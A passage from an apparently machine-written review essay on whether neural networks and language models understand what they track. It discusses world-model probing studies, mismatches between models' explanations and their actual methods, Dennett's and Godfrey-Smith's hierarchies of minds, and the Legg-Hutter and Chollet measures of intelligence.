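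Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the directions were consistent with any single map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same turns are open to both. So if the network accepts "left, left, right" after one route, it should accept it after the other. A network trained on random journeys passed this test 100% of the time when the researchers compared only the next turn, but only 50% of the time when they compared longer continuations. Most evaluations check only one step ahead and would have missed this failure.

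They also drew the map that each network's directions implied. It contained many streets that don't exist, including some with impossible orientations and others that passed over real streets. The directions for ordinary journeys were good, so a passenger might never notice the false streets.

Vafa told MIT News that when just 1% of the streets were closed, forcing detours, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A driver with a rough but coherent map would look for another route.

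Networks trained on random journeys handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes, probably because a record of shortest routes never shows what to do after a wrong turn. The same study ran a similar test on two Othello networks, replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Experts play well, so their games cover only a small part of what can happen.

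This fits the theorems about internal models, which require an agent to succeed at many goals or after many changes. It also complicates the case of Othello. The network trained on random games passes the detour test, yet researchers who examined a network of this kind found a collection of narrow rules. Enough narrow rules, if together they cover nearly every case, can produce the same behaviour as knowing the general rule.

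### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues later tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law of gravity.

Researchers generated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to continue them. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

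To test whether the network had anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. When given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network estimated the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

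That comparison is a little unfair. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network trained only on paths has almost no information about the planet's mass, which is one of the numbers in the formula. But this doesn't explain a formula that omits the distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 small intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any others, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together, and it never fully did. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from its symbols, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit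 came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that doesn't accurately represent how far away the sun is is unlikely to learn the law of gravity.

They removed this obstacle by giving new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the networks to correct for errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Their probes gave these results:

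| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

If nothing pulled on the planet, it would move as far in the next interval as in the last, so its next position would be 2 × current − previous. The true position differs from this by an amount that depends on the sun's pull. A network given only two positions has to calculate that difference to predict well, which is why it learns forces. A network given 100 positions can instead work out the ellipse and continue the curve.

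The failure in 2025 came partly from how the researchers presented the data. But the new results only partly support the idea that good prediction leads to deeper understanding. The networks given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions than those given two, so anyone choosing the best predictor would have chosen a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian model by giving the network fewer positions, and they knew to do this because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

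Liu and colleagues say that the Keplerian networks effectively memorise. This is rather harsh, because an ellipse is a real regularity that applies to orbits the network has never seen. Relying on ellipses would become a weakness if the planet stopped moving in one, for example because a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to do better in such cases, but call this speculation.

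### Explaining and doing

Unlike the orbit network, which cannot explain what gravity is, language models produce explanations. When a person gives a good explanation, it is usually a sign that they understand.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue that correct exam answers are an unreliable sign of understanding in models. A few questions can test a student because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. For example, someone who can define a sonnet can normally recognise one. A model whose mistakes follow a different pattern may correctly answer the questions that would reveal a person's confusion and still be confused.

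Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. They were then asked to classify examples, produce new ones, or edit existing ones to fit the concept. After a correct definition, the reported failure rates were 55% for classifying and 40% each for producing and editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it could tell that the word didn't rhyme.

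The 55% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of the classifications. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that random guessing on a yes-or-no question would count as 100%. It is also hard to know how unusual the models' failures are without comparable figures for people. Plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, but fail to find one in a simple game. The rhyming example is more persuasive, since few people who could explain the scheme and recognize that the word was wrong would have chosen it.

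*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and compared this with the model's own explanation. One group of features estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

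The model presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add because this helped it predict numbers. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method. Since the two don't match, we can't use the explanation as evidence of how the model adds. But the mismatch doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition, and its actual method is quite general. For example, the same feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model had to give the year of a journal's 36th volume, which required adding 1959 and 36.

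People have this problem too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most shoppers chose a pair further to the right, but said they chose it for the quality of the fabric.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tried to measure how often a model succeeds without a correct explanation, or explains correctly without succeeding. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 two kinds of problem and checked the results with GPT-5.2. The first was to make small programs run faster by choosing among 12 changes to how the computer translates them into machine instructions. The second was to improve the training of a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to the settings. Each time, the model received measurements, gave a hypothesis about the problem, made a change and received the result.

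He counted an action as successful if it improved the outcome, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Improving the classifier's training | 60% | 90% |

In one task from the first group, the model predicted that its changes would help the processor find data in its fast memory more often. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate at which the processor failed to find data there stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement. In one task from the second group, the model correctly attributed the unstable training to an earlier change. It then applied a standard remedy, but the classifier's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

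Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference lies in how much the model can observe. A processor's measurements reveal little about what happens inside it, so the model falls back on advice from its training data. This advice often works, but the model is wrong about why. The classifier's measurements show the problem directly, but finding a problem's cause doesn't show how to solve it. He concludes that understanding also requires an agent to act well because its explanation is correct.

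This requirement seems reasonable and would exclude a doctor who prescribed the right drug for the wrong disease. The paper's numbers are less convincing. The paper acknowledges that an explanation can pass its test by luck if the measurement moves in the right direction. The two tasks differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe. It would also help to know how often a randomly chosen change makes a program faster.

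The most serious problem is in an appendix, where he describes another test on the programs. He varied how many past attempts the model could see, and the average rate of successful actions was 33% at best. He doesn't explain why this was so far below 72%. If 33% is closer to the truth, the model's actions succeeded less often than its explanations, and the main finding for that task no longer holds.

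### The fractured understanding hypothesis

Freeborn proposes a general description of results like these. According to his fractured understanding hypothesis, deep learning systems often do understand something about their subject, but their understanding comes in pieces that work well locally and have little to do with one another. He distinguishes several ways in which this happens:

- The network's internal variables don't match the natural ones. Probes for black and white discs did poorly until Nanda asked about the player's own discs and the opponent's.
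- It uses many narrow rules instead of a few general principles, as with the rules for particular squares in Othello.
- A small change can move an input from one piece to another, so that performance suddenly gets worse.
- It relies on regularities that hold only in the training data, such as cows standing on grass.
- It mixes several factors together, so that no part of the network can easily be reused for a new task.

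Freeborn explains what is wrong with such a collection using an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory monstrous when evidence for one part doesn't support the others, as it would in a unified theory. A network's correct answer of 2 for 110 + 5 is a reason to trust its answer for 60 + 70 only after grokking, when the same procedure produces both.

Freeborn offers three reasons why fractured solutions are common. Large networks can represent a huge number of them. Training improves a network in small steps, so it is likely to find a set of rules that each help a little before it finds a general principle. And once the rules work well enough, the error is so low that further training does little to replace them. Arithmetic in language models seems to be an example. He cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models combine many rules of thumb that each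 narrow down the answer, rather than memorising sums or using a general method.

The hypothesis is hard to test because Freeborn says only that understanding is often fractured and accepts that some networks do better, so a single unified network, such as the one that learned modular addition, doesn't refute it. But he does expect unity when there is a simple regularity to find, the network can represent it, and some pressure, such as weight decay, favours simplicity. It would count against the hypothesis if networks regularly found general principles without these conditions, or stayed fractured when all three were met.

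Liu and colleagues' orbit networks provide some evidence on both sides. What the networks learned depended on the form of the data and the number of past positions they were given, as Freeborn would expect. He had trained a network on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, and it found the shape of the orbit only after he built in the assumption that orbits are ellipses. Liu and colleagues' networks had no such assumption built in, but those given 100 past positions still represented the shapes of the ellipses almost perfectly. A compact description was apparently the easiest way to make good predictions. To be sure that the networks used this description, someone would have to alter the encoded shape and see whether the predicted orbit changed to match.

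A network can also look fractured when it isn't. The Othello network's representation of the board looked more tangled than it was until Nanda found the right variables. Some of the other collections of rules may also follow a simple principle that nobody has thought of yet. We could test this without knowing the principle by teaching a network something new about a few cases and seeing how many of its other predictions change. For example, we could retrain an orbit network on a few solar systems in which gravity is twice as strong. If the network has one law, its predictions for solar systems of other sizes should change too, but if it has a separate rule for each kind of orbit, most of those predictions should stay the same.

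It is unclear whether newer language models are still fractured in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024. Among these, the models trained to reason at length before answering rarely rejected their own examples of a concept, while GPT-4o often did. The newest models in any of these experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. Chacón Sartori found that longer reasoning reduced mismatches between action and explanation from 50% to 20%, but the resulting programs were slower than the standard model's. So some symptoms become rarer, though this may be partly because a more cautious model tries fewer things.

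The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned a single task, so their failures aren't direct evidence about a model trained on most of what people have written. Better scores on ordinary tests won't show whether such a model fails in the same way, since the orbit network scored almost perfectly with a different law of gravity for every sample. Someone would have to repeat the detours, interventions and retraining on the newest models, and for most of those models only their developers have the necessary access.

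## Ranking minds by how they adjust

A network that predicts orbits accurately without a law of gravity ranks above a table of past positions and below Newton. Such systems could all be placed on a single scale, like the one Spencer used for organisms, which rose smoothly from yeast to astronomers. Later writers have instead tried to identify a few large steps, each of which adds a new way for a creature to become adjusted to its environment.

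### Dennett's four creatures

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) arranges minds in a hierarchy he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test. On every floor, one process produces candidates and another removes the bad ones. The idea goes back to *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), where Dennett argued that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming it, for instance by putting a clever little person at the brain's controls. He wanted an account of learning and thinking that avoids this mistake, as Darwin's theory of natural selection does.

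Darwinian creatures, the lowest level in the ranking, inherit a design that stays fixed for life. Those with worse designs leave fewer offspring, so the species adapts. A newborn's sucking reflex is Darwinian in this sense because the baby doesn't have to learn it by trial and error.

Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also adapt during their own lives. They try various actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. A rat that presses a lever by accident, gets food and then presses it more often is learning this way. They still depend on inheritance, since a creature that found injury rewarding would soon die. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett suggests that any purely Skinnerian creatures are probably simple invertebrates, and he mentions a large sea slug that researchers use to study conditioning.

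A creature that learns only by trial and error may die from its first error. Popperian creatures reject some actions before trying them, so that, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, their hypotheses die in their stead. To do this better than chance, a creature needs information about its environment in a form that can influence its choices. Dennett warns against picturing this information as a small copy of the world in the head. A flight simulator does copy part of the world, and pilots can use one to learn to avoid a fatal move, but they can also learn this from a book. Dennett's examples of Popperian creatures include the rats that learned their way around an empty maze, and so found food quickly when it appeared. They also include a rat that eats a new food, vomits because of a drug that experimenters have injected, and then avoids anything that smells like that food.

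Gregorian creatures use tools that others designed. The psychologist Richard Gregory, after whom Dennett named them, pointed out that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also gives its user more of it. Some groups of wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while others leave the termites alone, apparently because no member has discovered the technique. Dennett thinks words are the most important tools of this kind. Someone who does long division on paper uses a method that few people could have invented, and the method helps them decide what to think about next as well as what to do.

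### Competence without comprehension

Beavers can spend months building a dam. Dennett describes an experiment in which the researcher Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. They seem to have a strong urge to cover whatever makes that sound. In a river this usually stops a leak, but the beavers need not know that it does.

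Dennett compares two ways of designing a control system. A spy agency may tell each agent only what they need for their part of the mission, while a commando team tells every member the whole plan so that they can improvise. The first design works well as long as nothing unexpected happens. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest by making the same movements as the bird, and a film of the two would show no difference. The difference should appear when something goes wrong, for example when the right kind of grass runs out. Researchers tested the taxi networks in the same way, by sending them on detours.

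Dennett calls the beavers' ability "competence without comprehension." According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, bacteria and trees are obvious cases, but he thinks the same is true of most of what people do to stay alive. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) adds that comprehension is almost always optional and, where it exists, partial and variable, even in humans. He therefore recommends assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension until there is evidence for it. By contrast, the primatologist Frans de Waal thinks the simplest assumption about chimpanzees is that if they behave as we do, similar psychological processes are responsible.

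De Waal's assumption is reasonable for a close relative, since two species that recently shared an ancestor probably still share much of their psychology. It is harder to justify for a machine, which has no such ancestor. But Dennett's assumption is only about who has to provide the evidence, and is not a reason to think that a particular animal or machine lacks comprehension.

Dennett's tower ranks ways of becoming competent, and a creature's floor does not determine how much it comprehends. He calls his four creatures cartoons and writes that real Popperian creatures don't have the understanding that the cartoon suggests. The rat that avoids the smell has what he calls a cheap substitute for a model, and experimenters can easily trick it. Even on the top floor, people use words before they understand what words are, and in his view their understanding grows out of using them.

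### A tower that becomes a network

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks how much of this tower fits the evolution of real animals. He counts a set of abilities as tower-like if every animal with a higher ability also has the lower ones. By this standard, the tower's lower floors fit real animals fairly well, though he thinks one floor is missing.

The missing floor belongs to Humean creatures, named for the philosopher David Hume, which learn that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned that a bell predicted food. Unlike Skinnerian learning, this doesn't depend on the results of the animal's own actions. Suppose an animal capable only of Humean learning happens to press a lever, and food arrives. It can learn to expect food whenever somebody presses the lever, but this gives it no reason to press the lever again.

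Humean learning also needs less machinery. Suppose nerve cells A and B both connect to cell C, but at first only A's signal is strong enough to make C fire. If B is usually active when A makes C fire, and connections between cells that fire together get stronger, B will eventually be able to make C fire by itself. If A responds to food and B to a bell, the animal will then respond to the bell as it does to food. Skinnerian learning also requires a way for the consequences of an action to affect whether the animal repeats it.

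The evidence from animals fits this order. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 survey of invertebrates by Clint Perry and colleagues, which lists Humean learning in nearly every major group with a left and a right side, including in a worm with 302 nerve cells. Skinnerian learning is patchier. Researchers had reported it in bees and crabs but not in spiders or wasps, which can learn in the Humean way. He admits that experimenters may have used the wrong tests, and that they rarely publish failures.

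Above the Skinnerian floor, he replaces the tower with several paths that can separate and rejoin:

- Some animals learn abstract relations. Bees that learn to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to shapes of new sizes.
- Some can reason about causes. A creature that sees the wind shake fruit from a tree might realise that it could shake the tree itself. In a similar test with a puzzle box, two-year-old children found the shortcut and New Caledonian crows did not.
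- Some imitate others. Experimenters have found this even in tortoises and stingrays, which have little social life.
- Some make maps of their surroundings, as rats and honeybees do.

Bees seem able to abstract, imitate and map, but not to reason about causes in this way. Octopuses may be able to imitate and map but have little use for abstraction. So we can't infer from one of these abilities which others an animal has. Godfrey-Smith allows that researchers might still find one innovation behind several of these abilities, which would restore part of the tower.

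Godfrey-Smith also sets a higher standard for Popperian creatures than Dennett does. Dennett includes fish and many invertebrates because they use information to sort their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith objects that Humean learning already does this, since a dog that has learned what the bell means no longer acts blindly. In his view, a Popperian creature must work out what would happen if it took an action, and reject the action if the result would be bad. People can do this, but he thinks it is unclear whether any other animal can.

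An advanced ability need not make its owners better adjusted, either. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy them. Suppose the right behaviour adds 1 to an animal's score and learning it subtracts 0.2, so learners score 0.8. The first copiers score nearly 1, because they copy animals that have just learned what to do. As copying spreads, more of them copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. Their score falls until it reaches 0.8, at which point copying has no advantage. The whole population then averages 0.8, as it did before any animal could copy.

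### Grading bacteria by counting

Counting something might seem more objective than building a ladder, which depends on judgements about which abilities matter. Bacteria suit this approach because researchers can read their complete genomes and count the proteins that carry signals about conditions inside and outside the cell. *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria* (Galperin, 2005) did this for 167 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Microbes that live in stable places, such as inside a host's cells, had fairly primitive signalling systems, while those living in the open environment typically had sophisticated ones. According to *Comparative genome analysis of Burkholderia phytofirmans PsJN*, Galperin and colleagues used the term "bacterial IQ" for the total number of signalling proteins.

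Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, applies Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis to bacteria, using certain signalling systems as a proxy for complex behaviour. She notes that microbiologists already treat a larger number of signalling proteins as a sign of a more complex environment, but warns that this number is not always a reliable guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is.

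Genome size is one reason for caution. Galperin found that the number of signalling proteins grows roughly as the square of genome size. Suppose a typical genome of 4 million letters has 160 of them, so that one of 8 million has about 640. A bacterium with 8 million letters and 500 signalling proteins then has fewer than expected for its size, while one with 4 million letters and 250 has over 50% more than expected. The first ranks higher by total count, but the second ranks higher once genome size is taken into account. Neither ranking shows what the proteins do.

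A count also leaves out how the parts are connected. Dennett describes a simple vehicle, invented by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, with a light sensor and a motor on each side. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, so the side away from the light moves faster and the vehicle turns towards the light. If the same parts are rewired so that each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away.

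Lyon therefore proposes a procedure based partly on which signalling systems a bacterium has. She uses it to find species likely to show complex behaviour in a complex environment. This is a sensible use for such a measure, because researchers can choose which species to study and then test what the bacteria can do.

### A language-model agent on both scales

In Chacón Sartori's experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up programs and improve a classifier's training. The experiments are a good test case because he recorded both the agent's actions and its explanations. Newer models exist, but few studies report both. Chacón Sartori did not rank the agent on Spencer's scale or Dennett's, so the placements below are this report's interpretation of his results, and another reader might change several of them.

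| Spencer's dimension | Placement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach in space | As far as its instruments | It worked on a processor through a few measurements, but misjudged what was happening inside |
| Reach in time | Fair within a task, very short after it | It traced unstable training to an earlier change, but its parameters did not change as it worked |
| Speciality | High for the classifier, lower for programs | The measurement it mentioned changed as predicted 90% of the time for the classifier and 41% for programs |
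| Generality | Wide, though perhaps not in Spencer's sense | The same model handled two unlike problems, but with programs it seemed to fall back on standard advice |
| Complexity | Between the fish and the archer | It stated principles, but many changes to programs worked although its explanation was wrong |
| Co-ordination | Uneven | It correctly explained the unstable training, then chose a remedy that raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17 |
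| Integration | Possibly high | The standard model produced faster programs than one that reasoned for longer |

The placement for complexity relies on results for programs, where 72% of the agent's actions succeeded and 41% of its explanations were correct. If both figures cover the same attempts, at least 31% of attempts succeeded with a wrong explanation. In those attempts the agent would be relying on something other than the knowledge it was asked to explain, like an archer who hits the target while misjudging how arrows fall. But in Chacón Sartori's appendix, success rates on programs never rose above 33%, and at that rate every success could have come with a correct explanation.

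Co-ordination and integration conflict here, as they did for Spencer's billiard player. Longer reasoning made the agent's actions and explanations match more often, which looks like better co-ordination, but the programs were slower. Longer reasoning would therefore rank above the standard model by how well the agent's thoughts fit together, but below it by results.

The agent is just as hard to place on Dennett's ladder. It is Darwinian in one respect while it works, because its parameters are fixed, like an inherited reflex. Its training was largely Skinnerian. Dennett put the neural networks of the 1990s at this level, since rewards and errors gradually adjust their connections. During a task, the agent can also try something else when a change fails. But Godfrey-Smith counts learning as Skinnerian only if it changes how an animal responds the next time it meets a similar situation. The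 agent meets this requirement only while the earlier result is still in the text it reads, or if someone saves the result for later.

By Dennett's standard the agent is also Popperian, because it used measurements to choose among 12 or 24 possible changes before trying one. It is much less clear that the agent meets Godfrey-Smith's standard. It predicted the effect of each change, but most of its predictions for programs were wrong. The results don't show that it compared several changes by their likely effects and rejected the worse ones.

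The easiest case to make is that the agent is Gregorian. It learned from text that people wrote, explained itself in words, and chose a standard remedy that engineers had developed for the unstable training. But on Dennett's ladder, Gregorian creatures are a special kind of Popperian creature. The agent clearly has what the Gregorian level adds, but whether it counts as Popperian depends on whose standard we use. Godfrey-Smith's network fits this case better because it has a separate path for using other people's discoveries.

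The two scales also rank the agent and a dog differently. The dog is lower on Dennett's ladder because it has no words. But it ranks higher in one kind of reach in time, because it may dig up a bone days after burying it, whereas the agent starts each session with no trace of the last one unless somebody has saved notes.

### Whether degrees rule out a line

Spencer insisted that intelligence has no starting point, and Freeborn accepts that understanding comes in degrees. Someone might conclude that there is no real distinction between tracking and understanding:

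- We could arrange a long series of systems between a thermostat and a person who understands heating, in which each system differs only slightly from the next.
- A slight difference can't turn a system that merely tracks into one that understands.
- So no line anywhere in the series separates tracking from understanding, and the distinction isn't real.

Dennett makes a similar argument about sentience, the capacity to feel. He thinks it comes in every grade and that we are very unlikely to discover a threshold, although moral rules require us to draw lines anyway. Extending his claim from feeling to understanding would take a separate argument.

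The premises might show that there is no sharp line, but they don't show that there is no real difference. The same argument would erase the difference between day and night, because no single minute turns one into the other. The network that learned modular addition is a closer example. Its general procedure formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, so nobody could name the step at which it stopped memorising. But by the end it could not add without that procedure, which did not exist when training began.

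The drawback of a vague distinction is that there may be no correct answer about whether a system in the middle of the series understands, however much we learn about it. Someone who needs a yes or a no, such as a regulator, will have to choose a cut-off and admit that it is partly a convention.

Small steps can also add up to a change of kind, as when water warms gradually and then boils. In Godfrey-Smith's lever example, strengthening a purely Humean learner's expectation of food will never make it press the lever, because it has no way for results to affect its actions. The theorem about agents with many goals contains a similar change, from agents that succeed only at immediate goals to agents that also succeed at longer ones and whose choices therefore reveal a model.

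Dennett wants to keep both the gradual series and the changes of kind, which he calls plateaus. He was replying to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who found it hard to see how strengthening existing abilities could produce behaviour as new as ours. He accepts that he had said too little about how creatures get from one floor to the next. Between creatures that act blindly and those that test hypotheses, he suggests, there could be some for which certain options feel bad, like the smell of the food that made the rat sick. These feelings could gradually become more numerous and more accurate. If he is right, the first kind of creature could evolve into the second without a sudden leap, even though the two have different abilities.

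The argument also assumes that all the systems in the series can be put in a single order from less to more, which is often impossible when there are several dimensions. Suppose one mind ranks above another only if it is ahead on all seven of Spencer's dimensions, and each mind has an independent, even chance of being ahead on each dimension. The probability that either ranks above the other is then 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. More pairs will be comparable in practice, because real dimensions tend to rise together, as reach in space and time often do. But the dog and the agent still can't be ranked against each other, and it seems that bees and octopuses can't be either.

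We could get a single ranking by weighting the score on each dimension and adding up the results. Suppose the agent scores 3 for generality and 1 for reach in time, and the dog scores 1 and 3. If generality counts double, the agent wins by 7 to 5, but if reach in time counts double, the dog wins by the same score. We have to choose the weights according to what we want the ranking for, and James made the same point about Spencer's choice of correspondences.

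Someone could still make the argument about one dimension at a time, such as how many different purposes a system can use the same inner state for. A thermostat uses the bend in its strip for one purpose, while a person can use the belief that a room is cold for countless purposes. There is no exact number of uses at which understanding begins, but experiments can determine how many a particular system has. For example, experiments showed that networks trained on Othello moves could hardly use their internal representation of the board for anything except choosing a move.

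## Numerical scales of intelligence applied to AI

Whether a dog ranks above a language-model agent can depend on how much weight each ability gets. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for weights that don't depend on anybody's purposes. They started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. One of these, by S. S. Colvin, is close to Spencer's and equates a person's intelligence with having learned, or being able to learn, to adjust to the environment. Legg and Hutter summed up what such definitions have in common as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula.

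### Weighting environments by simplicity

On their measure, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

The agent π can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule, possibly involving chance, for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

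*K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ on a particular computer, the reference machine. The environment's weight, 2^(−*K*(μ)), halves with every extra bit.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with *K* = 3 and one with *K* = 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward when *K* = 3 | Reward when *K* = 5 | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
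| Narrow | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Broad | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.119 |

The narrow agent ranks higher, although it scores nothing in the second environment and the broad agent does well in both. This is strange for a measure of general ability. The full measure includes infinitely many environments, so a specialist usually loses far more than it does here. But a small advantage in a simple environment can still outweigh a large one in a complex environment.

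Legg and Hutter can't give infinitely many environments equal weight. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure, on average, to reward agents that reason this way.

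*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This disagreement matters a lot because, with equal weights, the broad agent in the example would win by an average of 0.85 to 0.5.

The scores also depend on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter note that changing it alters *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. They expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But a change of one bit is enough to reverse the ranking in the example. If the simpler environment takes 4 bits to describe instead of 3, the narrow agent scores 0.0625 and the broad one 0.075. So a comparison between two agents with similar scores may depend on the reference machine, which has nothing to do with either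 agent.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because *K* is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) try to estimate the score instead. One natural method is to generate environments by tossing a coin for each bit of their programs. Short programs then come up more often, so an agent's average reward in these environments already reflects the weights.

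The measure addresses James's objection to Spencer by giving every environment its own reward, so that adjustment always serves some end. But the importance of an end depends only on how many bits it takes to describe its environment. A moth's survival therefore counts no more than any other goal of the same complexity, which does not reflect the moth's interests.

### What a table-builder can score

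Legg and Hutter work out how some simple agents would rank. One keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the action with the best record but sometimes acts at random. They conclude that this agent ranks above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue plays only chess, which has a small weight in their measure because its rules take many bits to describe, whereas the simpler agent learns at least some regularities in a great many environments.

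An agent with a longer table ranks higher still. For example, it can learn to alternate between two actions when only a change of action brings a reward, which requires it to consider what it did before. But a longer table does not help much with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings nothing until the next turn, when the reward is sixteen times what resting would bring. An agent has to look ahead to choose the climb reliably.

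The measure therefore scores agents by how wide a range of environments they can adjust to. The table-builder only tracks which actions have paid off, yet it outranks a machine that searches through millions of chess positions. In practice, a system that only tracks could not score near the top, because it would do badly wherever it had to plan. In principle it could, because the formula puts no limits on an agent's inner workings. A vast table, like Block's conversation table but listing the best action after every possible history, would score as highly as an agent that worked those actions out.

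### Charging for knowledge and practice

A chess program may improve because its programmers build in more knowledge of chess, or because it practises on more games. Neither makes it any better at learning something else. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task that a system masters contributes

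generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to its score, and the measure averages these contributions over a stated range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the simplest good rule for the practice cases does not already supply. Priors are how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning.

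Suppose two systems master a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The other starts with 0.7 and needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. They play equally well, but on this scale the first is four times as intelligent.

Chollet wanted to discount memorised skill, and his formula does so in two ways. An exam that repeats the practice questions has zero generalisation difficulty, so passing it adds nothing to the score of a table that stores the answers. If a programmer foresees the new questions and adds their answers to the table, the table passes, but those answers count as priors, which lower its score.

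However, these quantities are hard to measure. Chollet defines them through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. For a language model, even a rough estimate of the priors would require finding out how much of each solution already appeared in trillions of words of training text.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we ordinarily mean by the word. Efficient learning doesn't amount to understanding either, since someone who took ten years to learn chemistry may understand it better than a student who passed a chemistry course in a month.

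### From puzzles to games

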